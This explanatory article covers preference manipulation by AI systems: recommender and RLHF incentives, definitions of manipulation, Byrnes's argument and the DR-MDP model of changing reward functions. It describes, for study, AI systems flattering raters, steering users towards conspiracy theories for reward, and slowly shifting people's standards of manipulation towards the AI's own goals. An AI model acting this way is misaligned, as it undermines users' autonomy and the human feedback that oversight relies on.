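# Preference manipulation by AI systems, and training them to ask before they influence users

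## Preferences, rewards and assistants that learn from users

Preference manipulation by an AI system is objectionable influence on what a person wants. It is a topic in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much of the research in that field takes people's wants as given and focuses on how a machine can learn and serve them. But wants change, and AI systems can change them, so a system scored on satisfying people can sometimes score higher by changing what they want than by serving the wants they already have.

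Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides her current request, but if it complies, it ignores an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

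The first half of the example involves no manipulation. In the second half, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she made the first request.

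The case raises the questions of when training favours changing the user over serving her as she is, and what would make a system ask first. Alice's assistant never raised the matter with her, and its objective, her future satisfaction, did not reward it for doing so.

### Agents, rewards and horizons

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts. The word does not imply a mind. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell gives the thermostat as an example: it measures the temperature and switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too hot. An agent's policy is the complete specification of what it does in each situation it may meet, and the thermostat's policy is those two rules. A chatbot's policy serves the same purpose, but it is a neural network with billions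 of adjustable numbers.

Nobody could write such a policy by hand. In reinforcement learning the developer supplies a reward instead, a number that arrives after each step and measures how well the step went. The learning algorithm tries actions, registers the rewards that follow, and shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. It aims at cumulative reward, the total over a run of steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

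Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting situation, and $R$ is the reward function, which turns these three into a number. $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps whose reward counts.

An agent's best action can depend on its horizon. Suppose a video site can show a user either a sports clip, which gets one click every day, or the trailer for a series, which gets no clicks today and two on each later day as the episodes come out. Over a horizon of one day the clip gets more clicks, one to none, but over four days the series gets more, six to four. Researchers call a system with a horizon of one step myopic, and a myopic system would never show the trailer. Many systems have no sharp cut-off and instead use a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight than early ones. The effect is similar, since giving the future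 more weight increases what an agent gains from actions whose rewards come late.

### Learning from clicks and from ratings

A recommender system is software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees. *Recommended Selves* (2026) reports that most social media recommenders rank a post by estimating how similar users engaged with similar posts. X's "For You" feed, for example, uses a neural network to predict how likely the user is to engage with each candidate post, then ranks posts by a weighted combination of those predictions, according to the description X publishes with the feed's code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the version X released in January 2026 removed every hand-designed feature. The network instead works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

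A ranker of this type predicts responses to individual posts, whereas reinforcement learning treats the whole series of recommendations as one problem. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the usual formulation. The situation is a record of recent behaviour, such as the user's clicks in each content category over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is the item or bundle of items that the system shows next. The reward is a click, a like or some other observable sign of engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, had already begun to use such methods. The reward depends on how the user responds at the moment of clicking, not on what they wanted when they joined the platform.

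Chatbots mostly learn from people's judgements of their replies, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives higher scores to the kind of reply people preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well. The developer uses the reward model in place of human judges because people could not read the enormous number of replies that training generates. Carroll and colleagues point out that the judges in the standard version compare replies in retrospect. They choose after reading both replies, so if a reply flatters or persuades them, it does so before they choose.

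### Stated and revealed preferences

A click and an answer to a survey are different kinds of evidence about what someone wants. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use two terms from economics and related fields. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choice, and a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. Commercial recommenders rely mainly on revealed preferences. Franklin and colleagues note that designers largely abandoned systems that used people's own ratings because those systems were worse at predicting behaviour.

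People's choices are incomplete evidence of their preferences, however. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because they recognised friends in the cover photos. Their clicks give a recommender no basis for treating them differently, though an article on federal politics would suit only the first. Franklin and colleagues cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann: observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine both what it prefers and how rational it is. Someone who clicks on one enraging post after another may enjoy rage, or may dislike it but be bad at resisting. Telling these apart requires an added assumption about how well people choose. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) calls revealed preferences an incomplete and at times misleading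 measure of what users value.

Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence, because people may answer dishonestly and the wording of a question can change the answer. Still, what people say they want differs enough from what their behaviour suggests that the choice between the two matters. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked of every tweet whether the user wanted to see more like it. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so users' behaviour favoured it. But when asked, users did not prefer the political tweets it selected,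 and those tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. Ranking by stated preference reduced the angry and partisan material, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

A later study suggests that "engagement" is too coarse a category. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X professed in autumn 2024 with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30). The posts that the algorithm promoted from that pool ran slightly against their values (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was marginally positive. The posts that users liked or reposted tended to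 fit their values. Those they replied to fitted much less well, since people also reply to argue, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation for the mismatch but have not tested it causally. If they are right, part of the problem is which behaviour the designers treated as a sign of preference.

### The assumption that preferences are fixed

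Carroll and colleagues write that existing alignment techniques represent what a person wants by a single reward function that does not change. This assumption is convenient because it lets a designer add a user's clicks from Monday to those from Friday as though both reflected the same preferences. If the user's preferences changed in between, it is no longer obvious what the sum measures, and if the agent's actions caused the change, the agent has influenced the measure of its own performance. Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption in a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, where the reward function can change, including through the AI's actions.

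Psychologists and economists have long had reasons to doubt that people's preferences are already formed before anyone tries to measure them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review several decades of this work in *Constructive Alignment*. Some preferences change without outside influence. People choosing between a small early reward and a larger later one often plan to wait while both are distant, then switch to the early one as it gets close. This kind of switch may fully explain Alice's order for fast food.

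Other results show that the way people are asked about their preferences can affect their answers. In a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, though the odds were the same. People's expressed preferences also shift depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is already an intervention in it. This is a difficulty for proposals to prevent preference manipulation by having AI systems ask users first.

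Choosing an option often leads people to value it more and the rejected option less. This can happen even with choices they never made. Franklin (2022) cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which the experimenters secretly altered participants' answers, and many participants then changed their views to match the altered answers.

These experiments support the claim that a click or a rating can help to form the preference that a system then records. A system that collects thousands of them from one person is therefore helping to form the preferences it measures. The experiments do not show that a news feed can overturn a settled conviction, because, as Kanwal and Tran note, choosing mostly changes preferences that were weak or uncertain to begin with.

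### Russell's account of the predictable user

The best-known statement of the worry is in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the central passage. Russell considers an algorithm that selects content to maximise clicks, and argues that the real solution is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than to learn what they like and show them that. A system can reliably serve predictable people items they will click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In this reasoning, the user's mind is part of the environment. A reinforcement learner changes its environment in whatever way raises reward, and nothing in a click-based objective exempts the mind. In a talk from the same year, quoted in *The Incentives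 that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), Russell says of such a system that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

Later papers usually credit the idea to Russell, though others had already published similar ones. In *What worries me about AI*, the engineer François Chollet argued that social networks can run an "optimization loop" on human behaviour because they both observe people and control what they read. Morlock Elloi (2018) reposted the argument to a mailing list that March. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018) built a mathematical model of a news aggregator that maximises clicks from a single user, who prefers news that confirms an existing opinion. Personalised recommendations favoured more extreme opinions in the model, and the effect was stronger when the recommender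 was more effective. *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), a Wired opinion piece by Russell, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, said that designers had wrongly "assumed that human tastes are fixed."

Russell also blamed these algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, a claim that went well beyond the evidence. The writer of the forum post accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that the recommenders of the day did, because making people more predictable is hard and might gain little compared with showing them what they already like. The writer also distinguishes changing what someone wants from telling them that something exists. The trailer in the earlier example raises later clicks, but the viewer may have liked that kind of series all along. Someone replied that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning for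 its notifications, which shows that the method was in use but not how it affected users. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell is more careful and says that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "according to the mathematical models that we've built", while the data that could settle the matter remain inside the companies.

In the same interview, Russell proposes a remedy. He argues that a machine that is uncertain what people want has an incentive to ask permission before it does something drastic, such as using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere to de-acidify the oceans. Social media is a harder case because it changes the very preferences the machine would be asking about. People whom a feed has turned into extremists don't complain about it, because they think they were deluded before. A rule that machines must leave preferences alone would be too simple.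 Russell observes that reading the *Financial Times* changes a reader's preferences, as do travel and a university education. Most people consider travel and university good for a person, and brainwashing and cults bad. Russell knows of no good general way to tell the two groups apart, and asks moral philosophers for help.

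## What separates manipulation from other influence

Philosophers were working on how to tell education from brainwashing long before Russell asked for their help with the problem. They have proposed several definitions of manipulation but have not agreed on one. Most of these definitions concern what one person may do to another, so applying them to a machine takes further work.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

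Influence is a general, neutral term, and manipulation is one kind of influence. An AI system influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have under some baseline, such as the system doing nothing. People also influence one another's beliefs, moods and behaviour. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) contrast manipulation with other kinds of influence, using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late.

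A manager who wants her team to work longer hours in summer might argue that customers shop later then, so staying would bring more commission, or she might offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the team members can weigh the reason she gives and still go home. If she threatens their jobs, she coerces them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. They still use their judgement, since a threat works only on someone who understands it. If she has no power to fire anyone, she also deceives them by making them believe something false.

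On this account, she would be manipulating the team only if she interfered with how they make up their minds without their realising it. Manipulators can do this by deceiving people, but they can also use the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the word "nudge" for any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing the financial incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts some dishes at eye level and others slightly out of reach. Some nudges may be manipulative. Minnesota once told its residents, truthfully, that 90% of them paid their taxes, to get the other 10% to pay. Susser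 and colleagues find this plausibly manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden, unlike the purpose of a nutrition label.

Recent work on language models makes similar distinctions but uses "persuasion" in two ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses it for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with "rational persuasion", which uses honest arguments and leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs.

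### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A year before the paper about Alice's assistant, Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they differ on four properties. Some require that the manipulator stands to gain, some that it intends the influence, some that the influence is covert, and some that the influence is harmful.

An AI system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of the system's decisions, the relevant parts of the world and the reward, with arrows for causal effects. If a path runs from a decision through the user's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. The diagram for a recommender that optimises for total clicks has such a path, because the posts a user sees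 today affect their preferences and therefore what they click tomorrow.

But a program that orders maths exercises to improve learning also has an incentive to change its students, and it would be useless without that incentive. Conversely, a language model can learn manipulative ways of talking by imitating novels and web pages, even when no reward in its training depends on how a reader changes. Analysts who use the diagrams must also decide for themselves where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin.

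A system can have an incentive without acting on it, so some definitions also require intent. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. They do not mean that the system has a mind or that its designers bear less responsibility. One possible test is to alter how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Other tests use the system's own model of the world to compare the action it chose with the alternatives, but that model is hard to extract from a language model.

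Requiring intent excludes accidents, such as when a system trying random actions during training happens to do something covert and harmful. "Manipulation" seems the wrong word for that. But intent alone doesn't make influence manipulative, since the maths program also plans its influence and nobody objects. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Market manipulation has to be intentional under United States law but not under United Kingdom law.

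Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether a system is trying to change them, but people may be mistaken about what it does, and the question itself may prompt a yes. How well people can predict the system's behaviour might serve as a proxy, but by that measure most software is somewhat covert, including much that seems innocent. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes the similar point about chatbots that if hiding an influence's source is enough to make it manipulative, any undeclared AI-generated influence would be manipulative.

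Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. This requires a baseline, and the choice of one is contentious. For example, if a feed's users become more left-wing than they would have without it, someone has to decide whether that counts as harm. Broader notions of harm include too much. One that Kenton and colleagues proposed for language models is based on bypassed deliberation and faulty states of mind, and they acknowledge that it might cover a story that plays on the emotions. Some manipulation also seems to do good. Making people opt out of organ donation instead of opting in greatly increases registrations, mostly through inertia.

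### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the defining feature of manipulation, and they argue for this with two cases about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends who want company tempt the person with the finest martinis. In the second, other friends know that the person worries about their weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person stays sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulates, although it brings about the better decision. The person could see the first group's pressure and take it into account, but in the second case they acted on someone else's plan without knowing it.

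Other philosophers have offered cases of open manipulation, such as a blatant guilt trip, Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness, and a man who openly tries to make a recovering alcoholic colleague relapse so he can beat her to a promotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging and threats to sulk among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. Susser and colleagues answer that if the targets cannot resist, the influence is coercion, and if they can resist but don't, they have merely acted on bad reasons.

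This answer is weakest for the alcoholic, because coercion is supposed to leave people's judgement intact and work through it, and someone overcome by a craving has not judged that a drink is the only acceptable option. Those who reject the hiddenness condition add that many human weaknesses can be exploited just as effectively when people know about them. On their view, manipulation undermines a person's ability to choose in line with their own goals, whether or not that person can see it happening.

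This dispute affects whether disclosure can stop AI systems from manipulating people. A clear enough notice about what a system is doing would end the manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden, but if it can be open, a feed that exploits a compulsion may still manipulate people who have read the notice.

Even those who accept the condition need to say what must not be hidden. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets would also have to explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. This reply depends on whether the influence defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on, and it is not obvious what a user may assume about a chatbot. *The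 Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) proposes a more specific condition for AI, which is that manipulation requires the system to be secretly optimising for a goal that users were not told about, never agreed to and have no reason to suspect. It treats whether the manipulation is wrong as a separate question.

Other accounts don't require manipulation to be hidden. The philosopher Klenk defines it as careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target good reasons. This definition fits a reward-maximising system rather well. An older account by Robert Noggle, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential but rejects, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make people violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. Applying this account to a machine would first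 require establishing which norms, if any, the machine represents.

### Four test cases

The table applies the four properties to cases that a designer of AI systems might have to judge.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor that instils a taste for mathematics | Yes, if the student's later effort earns reward | Yes, if it plans lessons to that end | Only if it conceals the aim | None obvious |
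| Graphic but true health warning | Yes, for the authority behind it | Yes | No | None obvious |
| Flattering chatbot | Yes, if raters prefer flattery | Hard to establish | For some users | Depends on the user |
| Feed that makes users predictable | Yes, if its reward is clicks over time | Only if it plans past the next click | For most users | Disputed |

Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation, to be cautious. Carroll and colleagues point out that this would include a tutor that tries to make mathematics enjoyable, even though a student could ask for this influence. On the hidden-influence account, the tutor does nothing wrong if it is open about this aim, but it manipulates the student if it hides the aim, even if the student is later glad of it.

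Graphic health warnings are a difficult case for definitions of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet tells most smokers nothing new and works through fear and disgust, so it is hardly rational persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says manipulation often either obscures the influencer's intentions or uses emotional vulnerabilities to bypass scrutiny, and the warning arguably does the second. Most people would still not call it manipulative, which counts in favour of defining manipulation as hidden influence.

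Some users notice flattery more easily than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and groundless agreement, but they often missed flattery and politeness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Some people who recognised a manipulative pattern accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting or convenient. If manipulation has to be hidden, the same compliment may manipulate one user and not another. Shi and colleagues avoid the question of intent by including patterns that emerge from training without anyone designing them in their definition.

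The best-known worry about AI and preferences is that systems will make users more predictable, but Susser and colleagues would not clearly count this as manipulation. They require that someone intends the hidden influence, and in Russell's account nobody does. The algorithm changes people because doing so improves its results. Carroll and colleagues extend intent to systems that plan, but that would cover only feeds that optimise over many steps. A ranker that predicts the next click does not plan, though Carroll and colleagues note that repeated retraining and tuning may push even such a ranker towards the most profitable changes in users. A test based on harm would not settle the question either, because people with more predictable tastes are not necessarily worse off.

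### Byrnes's argument that there may be no exact definition

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suspects that the search for a definition of manipulation will fail. Byrnes studies how to build safe AI with motivations modelled on those of the human brain, and wants to give it an aversion to manipulation that holds up however capable it becomes. The "messed-up ontology" of the title is a mistaken picture of what exists, in this case one that includes free will without causes.

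1. People's goals are partly undecided, and others can change them. An AI that helps people achieve their goals therefore needs a way to tell counsel, which changes goals acceptably, from manipulation.
2. People intuitively think of a person as having an inner self whose wants are the ultimate source of their actions. When something further back explains a want, such as a hunger hormone, the want feels less like their own.
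3. The everyday idea of manipulation relies on this picture. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and see the other person as his instrument.
4. But wants always have earlier causes, in biology, circumstances and other people. The uncaused source does not exist.
5. A very capable AI will come to understand people through those causes. The better it can predict them, the less sense it will make to it to leave their free will alone, so an aversion that depends on that idea may stop restraining it.

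Byrnes adds that people also label influence by whether they approve of it, using "counsel" or "inspiration" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they dislike. Skilled persuaders describe their own conduct in the flattering terms. An AI with some other goal might do the same, gradually shifting people's norms in its favour while counting everything it did as helpful advice.

These premises show at most that the everyday notion of manipulation is confused. A confused notion can still have an exact counterpart, and Byrnes accepts that many intuitive ideas about physics do. The further conclusion, that manipulation probably has no exact definition useful for alignment, depends on a review of candidate definitions. One stopgap, from the researcher Max Harms, would penalise an AI for moving people's values away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes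 objects that even plain facts change what people want.

Another proposed test counts influence as counsel if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he knows of no way to train the kind of AI in question to follow it, and he doubts that such reflection has a definite result. The proposal closest to common sense is that an AI should inform people without steering what they end up wanting. But Byrnes thinks the most valuable thing an advanced AI could do is explain surprising truths, which it cannot do well without caring whether people understand them.

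### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters on the post reject the idea that a person's will has to be uncaused to be their own. They think it is enough for an action to come from the person's own desires and reasoning, whatever caused those. This avoids the false metaphysics but leaves open the original question of which ways of changing someone's desires respect their reasoning. Another commenter, without mentioning free will, defines a central case of manipulation in which one party spreads falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the other false beliefs, and the other then acts in ways that serve the first. That seems right for deception, but it does not cover influence that changes desires by honest means.

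Harms replied that the stopgap applies only to ultimate values. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which would change their plan to go there, but it could not tell them harrowing stories about pigs to make them care more about pigs. Byrnes conceded that the original criticism might be an overstatement, but still found the distinction too abstract to instil in a brain-like system. Another suggestion in the thread answers the objection about explanation by having the AI aim for people to understand its evidence fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion.

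The boldest reply is that an exact notion of non-manipulation must exist. One commenter argues that intelligent systems solve large problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and that nothing would get done if the parts handling these kept overwriting one another's goals. The parts of any general intelligence must therefore have some way to avoid manipulating one another. The commenter calls this argument "frustratingly non-constructive", and Byrnes doubts that minds are divided into parts so literally.

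Many people who work on language models would have the system learn the distinction from human judgement, as it learns much else, instead of trying to define it. One commenter argues that this cannot be perfect but could be good enough. The developers would tell the AI not to do anything its users would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases for humans to decide. Byrnes worries that human judgement can itself be influenced, so a system with goals of its own could slowly shift the standard. Someone else imagines an AI that loves pink ponies and influences people only in ways they would never label manipulative. They might be appalled beforehand at where the process would lead, yet they would never object while it was happening. Alice approved of her assistant in much the same way. Byrnes notes that people should therefore judge the influence before it happens, since brainwashed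 people are happy with the result.

A definition may still be possible. Byrnes calls the conclusion a guess, makes no claims about language models, and rejects some candidate definitions only because they don't suit one type of AI. The pony example is harder to dismiss because it applies to any system that optimises against the judgement meant to restrain it.

### What a designer can use without a definition

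Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should take precautions without waiting for certainty. A designer can look for incentives to change users and remove them without first deciding which changes would be manipulative. They expect that much of the manipulation AI systems learn in practice will come from such incentives. Removing them has a drawback when a system is meant to influence users, as the maths program is. Designers can also make a system less covert by telling users what it optimises for. This helps people decide whether to use it, even if philosophers never agree that openness rules out manipulation.

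People can judge many cases without a definition, and a designer can train on those judgements. To limit the problem of shifting standards, the judges should assess an influence from a description, before anyone has undergone it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want for themselves, such as how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They warn that platforms have a direct interest in ignoring some of the answers.

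A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes that an AI need only be honest when it affects people's predictions about the results of their choices, but should get their explicit consent before changing their preferences. The commenter would probably agree to start enjoying salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first. However, a single true statement can affect both predictions and preferences, as the stories about pigs would. A designer could require the AI to ask whenever it is choosing what to say for its effect on someone's preferences. It would then have to ask before telling those stories, but not before mentioning that the shop is closed.

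## Why maximising reward can favour changing the user

A designer who wants to remove the incentive to change users first needs to know exactly when it exists. Carroll and colleagues define that incentive in the paper about Alice's assistant.

### A model in which the reward function can change

Their definition uses the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five components:

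$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

As in standard reinforcement learning, the model has a set $\mathcal{S}$ of situations the outside world can be in and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions open to the AI system. It adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything in the person that affects how they evaluate an action at a given moment, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times. The function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each combination of next situation and next cognitive state. It represents the system's influence on the person by letting their next cognitive state depend on the system's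 action $a_t$.

The model does not specify which changes in $\theta$ are real changes of preference. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, but it is debatable whether their preferences have changed or only their circumstances. Carroll and colleagues leave this distinction to whatever method the developer uses to learn rewards from people, and they expect such methods to mix preferences up with tiredness, bias and false beliefs.

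In the main example, Bob is either in his natural cognitive state or in that of a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores each action as follows.

| Bob's state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
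| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he loses interest. A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores all $H$ steps.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because one of his reward functions favours doing nothing at every step and the other favours conspiracy theories at every step.

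To train a system in such a case, the developer has to choose an objective $U(\xi)$, which assigns a single score to a whole trajectory $\xi$, the complete record of situations, cognitive states and actions. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of $U$. Carroll and colleagues prove that any choice of $U$ turns the DR-MDP into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the difficulty is in choosing $U$.

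They also argue that rewards and transitions alone cannot distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. In another example, Diana is tired and on the sofa with her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. The rewards and transitions are identical to those in Bob's example. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike.

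### When an objective creates an influence incentive

Influence needs a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. A person's cognitive states would still develop in some way, perhaps partly by chance. The probabilities of the different sequences $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ under inaction make up what they call the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

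$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person in this sense. If one optimal policy left the person's development alone, there would be no incentive, because the system could score just as well without changing anyone.

The definition is deliberately broad. Suppose an objective rewarded a system only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happened to change users. Carroll and colleagues would count this as an influence incentive, although changing users adds nothing to the score. It would be a side effect under definitions based on causal influence diagrams. The broad definition also covers welcome influence, such as the maths tutor's.

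It is not always clear what counts as inaction, because a news feed has to show something, and whatever it shows may affect the reader. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Scoring each step by the user's preferences at the time

One natural objective is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that $R_\theta$ gives to step $t$, with the steps numbered from 0. The real-time reward is then:

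$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_1}(1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(H-1)$$

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks implicitly has this objective, because each click reflects the user's state when they click.

Suppose such a system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, starting from his natural state. The first step gives a reward of $-100$, and it is the only step in which Bob's original objection to the whole plan counts. He is a conspiracy theorist from then on, so each of the remaining $H-1$ steps gives 100, and the total is $100(H-2)$. Doing nothing gives $10H$. With a horizon of two steps, doing nothing gives the higher total, 20 against 0. With three steps, influencing Bob gives more, 100 against 30, and with ten steps it gives 800 against 100.

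A defender of real-time reward could object that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score for the first step should be far below −100, and lower still when the horizon is longer. Carroll and colleagues answer that if Bob in his natural state may adjust his scores to get his way, so may Bob the conspiracy theorist, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's, without end.

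More fundamentally, real-time reward adds up scores from different cognitive states as though they were on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where maximising it favours influencing a person who prefers inaction in both their original and changed states. The person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in the original state, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in the changed state, so the margin is the same in both. But over two steps, influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 25, while doing nothing twice earns 10. Someone who takes the scores to measure happiness might accept this result, but Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a preference that the person holds in every state.

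### Scoring by later or earlier preferences

Another possibility is to let the person judge everything at the end. The final reward uses the last cognitive state, $\theta_H$, to score every step:

$$U_{\text{FR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_H}(0) + R_{\theta_H}(1) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(H-1)$$

This objective is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to it, since raters compare replies after reading them. The similarity is only rough, because a reward model combines the judgements of many raters, who often judge conversations they took no part in.

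Final reward gives a system even more freedom to change people than real-time reward does. In Bob's case, influencing him now produces more reward even at a horizon of one. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives it a score of 100. If it does nothing, he gives it 10. Final reward doesn't count his earlier objection. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and deception by chatbots can be understood as ways of winning over the person who will give the rating.

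The obvious remedy is to fix the standard before the system has had a chance to change it. The initial reward scores every step by the cognitive state the person started with:

$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_0}(1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(H-1)$$

A developer comes close to this objective by learning a reward model once and then training a system to maximise it over long interactions. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone, which seems right. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to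 question them. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state will ask for more of the same.

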